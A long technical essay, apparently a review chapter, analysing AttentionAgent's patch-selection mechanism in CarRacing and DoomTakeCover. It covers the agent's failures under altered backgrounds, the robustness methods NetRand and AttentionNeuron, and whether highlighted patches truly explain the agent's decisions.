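For the first test, Tang and colleagues drew an extra lane parallel to the real one and altered the blue value of its colour. The selected patches moved to the fake lane, and the car crossed over and drove along it. Tang and colleagues point out that most human drivers would not move to the opposite lane. They conclude that much of the agent's tolerance of new scenery comes from selecting the right things, not from reasoning about the scene.

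The comparison with human drivers is a little unfair, because they have already learned about lanes elsewhere. CarRacing has only one track, so training did not require the agent to distinguish the road it started on from anything else that looks like road. The design also makes this distinction difficult, because the patch selection cannot favour the lane it selected a moment ago, and the controller has no direct information about which lane the selected positions belong to.

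This does not explain why the agent preferred the fake lane. If patches from the two lanes had ranked equally, some of the ten positions would probably have fallen on each lane. The altered blue value may have made the fake lane's patches rank higher, because training did not control how a change of colour shifts a patch's query. With another shade of blue, the agent might have stayed in its own lane.

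### Video and noise in place of the grass

Next, Tang and colleagues replaced the green grass with YouTube videos. When the video showed a cat, the selected patches settled on the cat and the car stopped. A video of the fighting game *The King of Fighters* also drew the patches away from the road. In the ordinary game, the agent ranks the red and white markers at the turns highly. Tang and colleagues mention that the cat had a white belly, and its white fur may have produced a query similar to that of the markers.

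The last change replaced the grass with uniform random noise. The trained agent selected only patches of noise and scored −58 ± 12, which corresponds to visiting about 4% of the tiles over a full 1,000 steps. The small standard deviation means the car failed in nearly every episode.

### Why the background can take over the vote

The voting formula suggests how this happens, although Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Most of the votes come from background patches, which can also be selected as one of the ten. A new background can therefore displace the road by changing the votes that road patches receive or by receiving more votes itself.

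The example with four patches shows the first. With ordinary grass, the border patch received 2.61 of the 4 votes, mostly from the three grass patches, whose keys were 1. Suppose a new background changes those keys to −1 and leaves everything else as it was. Each background patch now scores the border at −1 × 2 = −2 and all three background patches, including itself, at 0. The exponentials are 0.135 for the border and 1 for each of the others, so the border receives 0.135/3.135 = 0.043 of each background patch's vote.

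| Vote cast by | to background 1 | to background 2 | to background 3 | to border | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background 1 | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.043 | 1 |
| Background 2 | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.043 | 1 |
| Background 3 | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.043 | 1 |
| Border | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.475 | 1 |
| **Importance** | **1.13** | **1.13** | **1.13** | **0.60** | **4** |

The border falls from first place to last, although its own pixels, key and query are the same as before.

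In the second way, the background votes as before, but one of its patches attracts more votes. Suppose the keys stay at 1 and that patch, perhaps a piece of white fur, has a query of 3 instead of 0. It then collects 2.53 votes and the border 1.05, so an agent that kept one patch would keep the fur.

To separate the two effects, one could run the trained agent on the noisy images but take the votes from the patches of an ordinary frame. If the road returned to the top ten, the votes from the noise patches had pushed it out. If the noise patches still ranked highest, they were stronger candidates even when ordinary patches voted.

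The controller cannot correct a bad selection, because it relies on the positions always referring to the same kind of thing. Pinto and Tavares point out that if the positions referred to different kinds of things, the controller could tell them apart only when each kind stayed in its own region of the screen or had its own place in the ranking. Noise patches do neither. Their coordinates lie in the same range as those of road borders, and the trained controller steers by them as if they were borders.

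### Retraining in the noise

Tang and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch with the noisy background, using different numbers of selected patches:

| Patches kept (K) | Score in noise |
|---|---|
| 5 | 452 ± 210 |
| 10 | 577 ± 243 |
| 20 | 660 ± 259 |

With K = 10, the agent gets around the track, but not well. Its score of 577 means it visits about 68% of the tiles if it uses the full 1,000 steps. Every selected patch was still on the noise when K was reduced to 5 or less, although Tang and colleagues had thought a smaller K might force the agent to select the road.

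Tang and colleagues write that the controller appears to have learned to avoid the selected locations. The car follows randomly generated tracks for two thirds of their length, which it could hardly do unless the positions contained information about the road. If the positions always fall on the background, the road is somewhere between them.

This would also explain why the score rises with K. Suppose the selected patches fall at random over the background. The chance that none falls in a region covering a tenth of the background is $0.9^K$, which is 59% for K = 5, 35% for K = 10 and 12% for K = 20. An empty region is therefore very weak evidence of road with five patches, but fairly good evidence with twenty. Tang and colleagues say the score also improves with larger K, up to 30, but give no figure.

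The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. If each score comes from 100 episodes, as in the other tests, the rise from K = 5 to K = 10 is almost four standard errors and the rise from K = 10 to K = 20 is a little over two. Each K seems to have had only one training run, so luck in training may explain part of either rise.

It may seem odd that evolution did not find weights that select the road, since the agent could then have driven as it does on grass. For patches of plain road, there may be no such weights. The rule that a patch halfway between two others can't outrank both extends to any weighted average. The noise patches average out to a mid-grey of about 0.5, while plain road is a grey of about 0.4. This is the same as four fifths of the mid-grey and one fifth of black, the colour of the instrument panel. It follows that, approximately,

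$$\text{importance}_{\text{road}} \le \tfrac{4}{5}\,\overline{\text{importance}}_{\text{noise}} + \tfrac{1}{5}\,\text{importance}_{\text{black}},$$

where the bar means the average over all noise patches. Whatever the weights are, plain road cannot rank above both the black patches and the average noise patch. In the first case, the many black patches in the panel come before it. In the second, so do a good share of the noise patches, probably more than ten.

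The argument does not cover the turn markers, whose colours are more extreme, or patches that contain both road and noise. But it fits the finding that changing K did not bring the selected patches back to the road, and it suggests that the problem is partly the form of the vote, which training cannot change.

Pinto and Tavares' proto-object agent might cope better with the noise background, since it can prefer a mid-range grey and discards the thinnest regions. Most connected regions in the noise would be tiny, while the road would still be one large region. A video background would be harder, because a cat in the video would also be a large region. Pinto and Tavares did not test either background.

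### Four pictures as backgrounds

In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021), Tang and Ha measured the problem by replacing the grass with four different pictures and testing four agents on them without retraining. The pictures are labeled KOF (evidently *The King of Fighters*), Mt. Fuji, Ukiyoe (a style of Japanese woodblock print) and DS. Each score is an average over 100 episodes.

| Agent | Ordinary game | KOF | Mt. Fuji | Ukiyoe | DS |
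|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 901 ± 54 | −81 ± 4 | −57 ± 38 | −107 ± 50 | −56 ± 23 |
| NetRand | 480 ± 144 | 20 ± 84 | 356 ± 159 | 533 ± 111 | −27 ± 34 |
| NetRand + AttentionAgent | 885 ± 64 | −51 ± 14 | 709 ± 94 | 656 ± 131 | 122 ± 134 |
| AttentionNeuron + AttentionAgent | 801 ± 147 | 646 ± 189 | 503 ± 152 | 661 ± 140 | 171 ± 146 |

AttentionAgent fails completely on all four pictures, so breaking it requires neither movement nor pure noise. Its average of −107 on Ukiyoe shows that the −100 penalty for straying far off the track applied in these tests.

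The other three agents have an input layer intended to make the scenery matter less. Their scores vary widely from picture to picture, and none reaches 900 on any picture.

### NetRand: random recolouring during training

*Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced NetRand, which places a convolution layer with random weights in front of the agent and redraws those weights repeatedly during training. The layer replaces each pixel with a random mixture of the colours in and around it, so the same scene appears in many colours and textures while the outlines of objects mostly survive. An agent that relies on one shade of green does badly under most of these draws, so training favours features that remain useful under all of them.

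The random layer also makes the agent's behaviour vary from one draw to another. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues can average the policy over several draws when they use the trained agent:

$$\pi(a \mid o) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi\big(a \mid f(o;\phi_m)\big).$$

Here $o$ is the image, $a$ is an action, $f$ is the random layer and $\phi_m$ is the $m$-th set of random weights. Lee and colleagues report that the method clearly outperformed several forms of regularization and data augmentation in the platform game CoinRun, in exploration tasks in DeepMind Lab, and in simulated robot control.

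CarRacing was too difficult for NetRand alone, which scored only 480 on the ordinary game. Tang and Ha therefore used NetRand as an input layer for AttentionAgent and trained the combination by evolution. The combined agent scored 885 on the ordinary game, close to AttentionAgent's 901, and did far better on Mt. Fuji and Ukiyoe.

The example with four patches suggests why. If a random layer sometimes gives the background a key of 1 and sometimes a key of −1, a ranking that needs votes from green grass fails about half the time, so evolution should favour one that works with both. But random recolouring doesn't add new objects to the scene, so a picture full of figures still introduces strong candidates of a kind that never appeared in training. This may be why the combination failed on KOF, though the published scores alone can't confirm it.

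NetRand alone scored higher on Ukiyoe (533) than on the game it was trained on (480), a difference of almost three standard errors. The picture may have made the road stand out more clearly than grass does. If so, an agent can score well on a changed background without ignoring it.

### AttentionNeuron: recoding the image before the selection

AttentionNeuron, the input layer that Tang and Ha designed for shuffled patches, takes four successive frames in greyscale and cuts them into 256 patches of 6 by 6 pixels that do not overlap, so that each patch contains 144 numbers. For each patch, the layer computes two things:

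- a key, from the differences between successive frames within the patch and the agent's previous action
- a value, from the 144 numbers themselves

The queries do not depend on the image. They come from a fixed bank of 1,024 vectors, $Q$. If $K$ and $V$ hold the inputs to the keys and values of all 256 patches, the output is

$$m = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(QW_q)(KW_k)^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{16}}\right) VW_v.$$

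Each of the 1,024 rows of $m$ is a code of 16 numbers, made by averaging over all the patches with different weights. Shuffling the patches changes only the order in which the terms are added, so the codes stay the same. In CarRacing, the agent still scored 732 ± 161 on average when Tang and Ha reshuffled the patches every 25 steps.

Tang and Ha arrange the 1,024 codes in a 32 by 32 grid and pass this grid to AttentionAgent as if it were an image. Each cell counts as one patch, and the controller receives the grid coordinates of the top ten cells.

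The agent with AttentionNeuron has the best average over the four changed backgrounds, 495 against 359 for NetRand with AttentionAgent. But its whole advantage comes from KOF, where it leads by 697 points. On the other three backgrounds it averages 445, and NetRand with AttentionAgent averages 496. With only four backgrounds, the order of the two methods depends on which pictures Tang and Ha chose. They describe the new agent's losses as mild on most backgrounds. It kept 81% of its ordinary score on KOF and 83% on Ukiyoe, but only 63% on Mt. Fuji and 21% on DS.

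Tang and Ha suspect that the layer has learned to remove irrelevant information before the hard selection. The experiment does not isolate the cause, because the layer changes several things at once. It removes colour, adds three earlier frames and the previous action, and has about 4,200 weights, more than all of AttentionAgent.

Using frame differences could matter a good deal. If a background picture stays fixed on the screen while the road moves, the differences are zero except around the road, the car and the instrument panel, so the keys would separate road from background whatever the picture showed. Letting the picture scroll with the track would test this, as would giving frame differences to an ordinary AttentionAgent.

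### What the recoding costs

The original agent selects ten places in the image, so its controller is cut off from the rest. With AttentionNeuron, the agent instead selects ten codes, each of which can mix information from all 256 patches. Part of the background may therefore reach the controller through any of the ten codes, and the first layer has to give it little weight.

The coordinates also mean something different. The codes do not depend on the order of the patches, so a code's place in the grid cannot record where a patch was in the image. A selected cell at (0.3, 0.7) is more like an entry in a learned codebook than a point on the road, and highlighting it on the screen would make no sense. Tang and Ha do publish images with highlighted patches for this agent, mostly on the road boundaries. They highlight the patch with the largest weight in each of the 1,024 codes, which gives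 between 10 and 20 different patches at each step. These images show the first layer's soft attention, not the ten selected cells that the controller receives.

The driving suffered too. The agent scored 801 on the ordinary game, well below the 900 required. It also steered constantly from left to right, even on straight road. Tang and Ha suspect that it did so because swerving produces larger frame differences, and hence more information about the road. They reduced the problem by blending each set of codes with the previous one:

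$$m_t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,m_t + \alpha\,m_{t-1},$$

where a small network sets $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, from the previous action and the state of the controller.

Training ran for 4,000 generations, twice as many as in the 2020 experiments. The total of about 16.4 million episodes took around ten days on 256 processors.

*Optimizing Sensory Neurons* addresses this cost with the nonlinear function of the keys that raised the average score after 800 iterations from 383 to 827. The function is

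$$K' = K^2 + 2K + Q\,|1+K|.$$

Since $K^2 + 2K = |1+K|^2 - 1$, the new key depends only on the old key's distance from −1. With this change, training to convergence took 25 days instead of 73 on a single workstation.

The score of 827 is close to the 801 that Tang and Ha reached after 4,000 generations, so the change seems to save time without lowering the final score. We don't know whether the changed agent still tolerates new backgrounds. The paper cites generalization to new conditions as one reason for its use of CarRacing, but it reports CarRacing scores only for the ordinary scenery. Faster learning on one background could just as easily make an agent depend on that background more.

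### Newer methods on distracting backgrounds

Research on distracting backgrounds has since moved mostly to the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that an agent has to balance or move, with a maximum score of 1,000 per task. The tests are more systematic than those of 2020 and 2021. *VIGOR* (2026) follows a protocol with seven kinds of visual change, including changes of colour, lighting, background and camera position. It tests agents on six tasks without retraining, with an easy and a hard level of each change. Comparing the two levels can show whether an agent fails gradually or suddenly, which a test with one picture or one red blob cannot do.

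Video backgrounds are still hard for standard methods. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) reports scores for two conventional algorithms trained with augmented images and tested on held-out videos. The algorithms averaged 270 ± 55 and 343 ± 43 over six tasks after 500,000 steps.

Specialized methods do much better, although on a different benchmark, so the scores are not directly comparable. In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026), a separate network removes the background from each image and keeps the body in the foreground before the policy receives it. This method averaged 797 over five tasks on the benchmark's harder video setting, compared with 762 for an earlier method, FTR, and about 750 for another, SMG. The separate network learns from pairs of images that come partly from the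 same benchmark, so, unlike AttentionAgent, it has trained on this type of distraction.

*GIRL* (2026) gets this experience from DINOv2, an image network that other researchers had already trained on a very large collection of photographs. According to the paper, DINOv2's summary of an image changes little when the background changes, but a lot when the body in the foreground moves.

*StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent trained to reconstruct images learns most about whatever covers most of the frame, because every pixel counts equally in the reconstruction error. This is the closest parallel to the failure of AttentionAgent's patch vote, where the ranking has a similar bias because every patch has one vote.

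Their remedy is to train the attention on two tasks that don't depend on area: predicting which action the agent took from what the network selected in two successive frames, and recognizing which frames follow one another. Scenery that changes at random helps with neither task, so training does not reward selecting it. A separate part of the network reconstructs the image, but the training procedure blocks the reconstruction error from changing the attention. In a test environment with random video backgrounds, Zhang and colleagues found that the network kept the shape, colour and size of the relevant object almost perfectly over 15 steps of prediction. Versions without one or more of the three main components lost some of this information.

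This signal would be weak for the fireballs in DoomTakeCover, which move whether or not the player does and so help little in predicting the player's action. Zhang and colleagues also built a version that predicts rewards, and report that it is better at tracking relevant objects the agent does not control.

In CarRacing, everything attached to the ground, including the grass, moves across the screen when the car turns. Predicting the steering would help the agent ignore a picture that stays fixed on the screen, but a patterned field beside the road would be as informative about the steering as the road itself. Good results on the Control Suite, where the relevant object is usually the body that the agent moves, may therefore not carry over to CarRacing, where the agent has to find the road in the scenery.

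## What the selected patches reveal about the agent's decisions

When a cat video replaced the grass, the highlighted patches lay on the cat, which showed that the selection had gone wrong and the controller was steering by useless positions. Few agents that play from pixels are so easy to diagnose. Tang and colleagues call their agents self-interpretable and claim that "their policies are directly interpretable in pixel space". Part of this claim follows from the agent's design, but the rest depends on whether people interpret the highlighted patches correctly, which Tang and colleagues did not test.

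### What the design guarantees

Let $p_1, \dots, p_{10}$ be the ten selected positions in order of importance, and $m_{t-1}$ the state of the LSTM after the previous frame. The action is then

$$a_t = g(p_1, \dots, p_{10},\, m_{t-1}).$$

The current image affects the action only through the ten selected positions. If the memory is the same, two frames that yield the same positions in the same order must produce the same action, however different they look. The memory has also received only selected positions. If it starts every episode in the same state, a recording of the selections since the start contains all the information the controller has had available.

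Ordinary attention maps don't guarantee that an agent's decision depends only on the highlighted regions. In an agent with soft attention, such as the Atari agent of Mott and colleagues, regions with small weights still contribute to the result. Attention layers also usually work on features that earlier layers have computed from a wide area of the image, so the information at a bright spot on the map may have come from somewhere else.

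Saliency maps, another common tool, are heatmaps that estimate how strongly each part of an image influences a network's output. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder et al., 2025) points out that different methods can produce different maps, and that there is no known correct map to check them against. AttentionAgent's patch positions don't have to be estimated, because they are the controller's input.

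A picture of the selected patches shows their pixels, which the controller lacks. A person can see that a highlighted square contains a fireball, but the controller has no direct information about what the square contains.

### What the patches contain

Tang and colleagues drew the selected patches as white squares over the game image, making the most important ones the most opaque. In CarRacing, most of the squares lie on the border of the road, and they shift to the turns before the car changes direction. The squares are mostly on the left, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the car always driving a closed loop counter-clockwise. A patch's side of the screen cannot itself affect its rank, so the patches on the left must also differ in content, perhaps by having grass on their left and road on their right.

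In DoomTakeCover, the selected patches lie on fireballs and monsters. When the player nears a corner, some also lie on the wall, and the agent changes how it dodges instead of getting stuck.

Tang and colleagues also recorded the importance of the patches in 20 test episodes of each game, plotted a histogram of the top 5%, and looked at sample patches from different ranges:

| Importance | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
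|---|---|---|
| Highest | red and white markers at the turns | fireballs |
| Around the top 5% cutoff | road borders | wall texture |
| Close to zero | mostly featureless | mostly featureless |

In a caption in the web edition, Tang and colleagues describe the most important CarRacing patches differently, as places near the car, followed by road shapes. The two descriptions are compatible if many of the sampled markers were close to the car.

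The samples are good evidence that the ranking separates useful objects from plain background, but weaker evidence about what the controller uses. The top 5% is about 26 patches per frame, and the controller receives only ten, so a patch near the 5% cutoff would usually not reach the controller.

The histograms were similar from one episode to the next, which Tang and colleagues take as a sign that the agent's behaviour is coherent and stable. But importance depends only on the image, and the frames of one game look much alike, so a selection with random weights would probably also produce similar histograms in every episode. It might even pick sensible patches, since one of kachayev's random selections scored 736 with the original controller. One would have to compare the trained agent's patches with those of an untrained agent to show what training contributed.

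The selected patches shift to a turn marker before the turn because the marker has come into view and ranks highly. The ranking receives no signal from the controller, so this shift would happen even if the controller made no use of the marker. It therefore doesn't show that the agent is preparing to steer.

### How the other 519 patches can affect the action

The controller has no access to the unselected patches, but they affect how patches are ranked for selection. If an experimenter changes pixels outside the ten selected patches and holds the selection fixed, the controller receives the same 20 numbers, so the action can't change. This is true whatever the agent's weights are, so the result would reveal nothing about what the agent has learned. Painting over the selected patches under the same condition would have no effect either, because the controller doesn't receive their pixels.

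Suppose instead that the agent ranks the patches of the altered image again, as it does when the scenery changes during play. The alteration may bring different patches into the top ten or reorder the same ten, and either may change the action.

The number of possible selections limits how much information about the image can pass through the ranking. There are 529 choices for the first place, 528 for the second, and so on down to 520 for the tenth, so one frame can convey at most

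$$\log_2(529 \times 528 \times \cdots \times 520) \approx 90 \text{ bits}.$$

About 22 of these 90 bits come from the order of the list and 68 from which patches are in it. The bottleneck is very narrow compared with the resized frame, which takes up 221,184 bits, but wide compared with the choice between left, right and staying still, which takes less than 2. In practice the agent must be conveying much less than 90 bits, since neighbouring patches tend to rank together and its keys and queries are short. But the limit leaves plenty of room for information about patches that the picture does not show.

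For example, in a made-up driving game, the car must turn left when a panel on the screen is lit and right when it is dark. The image has four patches: one on the left border of the road, one on the right border, and two on the panel. The agent keeps two of the four. Each key and query has two numbers, and the example again omits the division by $\sqrt{147}$.

| Patch | Key | Query |
|---|---|---|
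| Left border | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Right border | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Panel, lit | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Panel, dark | (0.5, 1) | (0, 0) |

When the panel is lit, each panel patch scores the left border at 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, the right border at 1, and both panel patches at 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, so the left border receives 61% of each panel patch's vote and the right border 22%. The border patches have keys of zero and split their votes equally. The totals are:

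| Panel | Left border | Right border | Each panel patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit | 1.72 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Dark | 0.95 | 1.72 | 0.67 |

The agent always selects both border patches, but lists the left one first when the panel is lit and the right one first when it is dark. A controller that turns towards the first position in the list plays this game perfectly. Anyone looking at the highlighted patches would conclude that the car follows the borders of the road, although the panel determines every turn. The highlighting reflects the panel's state only in which of the two squares is more opaque.

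### Selections that encode the answer

This possibility is a known problem in research on explaining classifiers. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that train two networks together. A selector picks a few features of the input, and a predictor must answer from those features alone. The selected features then serve as the explanation. With one such method, L2X, the predictor identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel.

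One pixel does not contain enough information to identify the digit. The selector had identified the digit from the whole image and then chosen a pixel whose location encoded it, and the predictor had learned this code. Jethani and colleagues proved that, if the input fully determines the answer and has at least as many features as there are possible answers, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features never selects more than one feature.

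They also proved that such methods can leave out features that only determine which other features matter. Their example is a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. An abnormal result might make heart imaging the best guide to a patient's risk of death, while a normal result might make a chest X-ray more useful. The selector can use the blood test to choose between the two images and then select only the image, so the explanation omits the blood test even though it matters for every patient. The panel in the driving example has the same role as the blood test.

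AttentionAgent meets the main condition for this problem, because evolution trains its selection and controller together. It is also more exposed to the problem than L2X, because its controller receives only the locations of the selected patches, while L2X's predictor also receives the values of the selected pixels. It is still uncertain whether a selected location has the simple meaning it appears to have, such as "there is a fireball here".

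*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding in terms of conditional dependence. Roughly, a selection encodes the answer if knowing which inputs were chosen helps to predict the answer even when their values are already known. An explanation without encoding contains all the informative inputs used to produce it, a property Puli and colleagues call "what you see is what you get". AttentionAgent's design does not guarantee this property, because patches outside the top ten can influence the ranking.

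AttentionAgent probably doesn't encode whole decisions in this way. The proofs assume a selector that can choose any feature for any input. AttentionAgent ranks patches by a few weighted sums of their pixels, without information about their positions, so it can't pick an arbitrary patch on the left to mean "go left".

kachayev's experiments in CarRacing point the same way. If the controller depended on a private code, a selection with random weights would be very unlikely to match it, yet the original controller drove fairly well with the best of them. The new controllers that kachayev trained for the original selection are weaker evidence. As *Don't be fooled* (2023) explains, a newly trained model can learn to infer the answer from the locations of the missing features, so its success does not rule out encoding.

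Jethani and colleagues proposed a test called EVAL-X, which uses a separate predictor trained on random subsets of the input. This predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so it can't have learned to infer the answer from which features were selected. If it predicts poorly from the selected features, their values alone do not support the answer.

A version of EVAL-X for AttentionAgent would train a network to predict the agent's action from the pixels and positions of randomly chosen patches in the last few frames, then test it on the patches the agent selected. Accurate predictions would mean that the selected patches contain most of what a person needs to anticipate the action. They would not fully rule out encoding. Puli and colleagues proved that EVAL-X does not always rank explanations without encoding above those with it, and developed another score, STRIPE-X, that does.

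### Patches whose obvious meaning may be wrong

In DoomTakeCover, the agent often selects patches in the status panel at the bottom of the screen, especially on the portrait of the player's character, even though the portrait has no part in dodging fireballs. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses these patches as reference points to estimate how far away the fireballs are, but they did not test this.

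The explanation is doubtful because the portrait never moves, and a constant input has the same effect as the bias terms the controller already has. The game is also in first person, so a fireball's position on the screen already shows where it is relative to the player. The portrait might instead fill places in the top ten when few fireballs are in view. Or its rank might be informative, since it drops down the list when more important patches appear.

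One could test the anchor explanation by shifting the portrait's coordinates 0.1 to the left in the controller's input. If the controller measures distances from the portrait, it should respond as if every fireball had moved 0.1 to the right.

The CarRacing agents that Tang and colleagues retrained on a noise background are a clearer case. If their controller has learned to avoid the selected patches of noise, a viewer who thought the car steers towards those patches would have the strategy backwards. The avoidance is only an inference from how the car drives. One could test it by giving the controller ten patch positions with a gap on one side and seeing whether the car steers into the gap.

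A third example is the DoomTakeCover agent of Pinto and Tavares that selects only the rightmost monster. The agent moves in a steady rhythm, although the selection might suggest that it watches the monster to dodge its fireballs. The fireballs are lost when the agent reduces the image to eight colours, before it ranks the patches. The role of the monster's position is less clear. Pinto and Tavares do not report replacing the position with a constant, so the rhythm might not depend on the image at all.

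Pinto and Tavares's retrained patch agent survived about as long, so they suspect that its controller may also ignore the positions of the fireballs. If so, the highlighted fireballs would not explain how the agent survives.

The scores support this conjecture only weakly. Going by the published confidence intervals, the true difference could be anywhere from 53 steps in favour of the single-region agent to 111 steps in favour of the patch agent. Pinto and Tavares also write that their ten-region version, which survived longer, seems to react more to fireballs. The original AttentionAgent also survived longer, so it may react to them too.

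### Counterfactual tests on other agents

People often explain an agent's behaviour from pictures like these without testing the explanation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed 90 papers on deep reinforcement learning and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps. Only three of these claims had further experimental support, and none of the nine based on attention maps did.

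Atrey and colleagues then tested some typical interpretations by changing the game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, their saliency map was bright around a gap in the wall of bricks. When they moved the bricks sideways, the strength of this bright area depended on where the gap was on the screen. Before this test, the bright area had seemed to fit a popular belief that agents learn to aim at such gaps.

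In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, such as by fixing it or changing it at random. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. So the agent depended on a part of the display that plays no role in the game, but the saliency map did not show how much each change would reduce the reward. The portrait in Doom could matter to AttentionAgent in a similar way.

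They also had the impression that enemies became more salient as they came closer to the player. But they found no substantial relation between distance and saliency, either in 1,000 recorded frames or when they moved the enemies.

These results do not apply directly to AttentionAgent, because saliency maps estimate influence, whereas selecting patches is an actual step in the agent's computation. But the selected patches don't necessarily show what determined the action either, since a fireball's position may reach the controller and still have little effect. The controller has 1,280 weights on its 20 inputs, few enough to check whether some places in the list of selected patches get almost no weight.

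Beylier and colleagues show that attention can predict how an agent behaves, but that the prediction needs to be tested. They measured each object's share of attention by adding up saliency over the whole object, such as the ball or the bricks. In Breakout, agents trained with the algorithms DQN and QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with PPO and A2C. When they changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost most of their reward, while the PPO and A2C agents kept theirs. Changing the score display and a wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

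In a version of Pong with two balls, the agents studied by Beylier and colleagues interacted most with the ball that had received more attention, even after the balls swapped colours. The evidence covers ten agents for each algorithm in Breakout and 20 for each version of Pong, which makes it stronger than a few pictures of one agent. Even so, Beylier and colleagues write that attention profiles alone cannot establish whether the policy uses particular features.

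Similarly, recolouring the turn markers or the fireballs should hurt AttentionAgent's performance more than recolouring things it rarely selects. The 2020 tests included no such change.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The most useful experiment would change one thing at a time in DoomTakeCover and record the agent's next action. The experimenter would stop the game when a fireball is approaching, save the state of the game and of the LSTM, and then continue from that point in several ways:

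| Change | If the agent dodges the fireballs it selects | If it moves in a rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Move the fireball to the player's other side and rank the patches again | the agent often changes direction | hardly any change |
| Keep the original list and change only the fireball's coordinates | the same changes of direction | hardly any change |
| Keep the original list and move a wall patch's coordinates equally far | smaller or fewer changes | hardly any change |
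| Change only unselected patches and rank again | few changes | few changes |

The first two rows together would show whether the highlighted fireball itself affects the action. If moving the fireball in the game changes the action, but changing only its coordinates in the list does not, the effect must come from other changes in the ranking. The last row measures the influence of patches that were not selected. If altering them often changed the action, the selected patches would not fully explain the agent's decisions, even if the agent does dodge fireballs.

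The altered images should look like ordinary frames, because otherwise the test would show how the agent responds to unusual images. Atrey and colleagues used versions of the Atari games in which they could move objects directly, and they note that editing the image takes more work. They also warn that repeated changes work poorly with agents that have a memory, because earlier changes can affect later actions. Each continuation should therefore start from the saved state and contain only one change.

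The experiment needs no retraining and would be much less noisy than comparing survival times. With 400 saved moments, the share in which the action changes would have a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. The same method would work in CarRacing, using road borders or turn markers instead of the fireball and measuring changes in steering angle instead of direction. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AttentionAgent. It would have to include agents from several training runs, since agents that select similar-looking patches could have learned different strategies.
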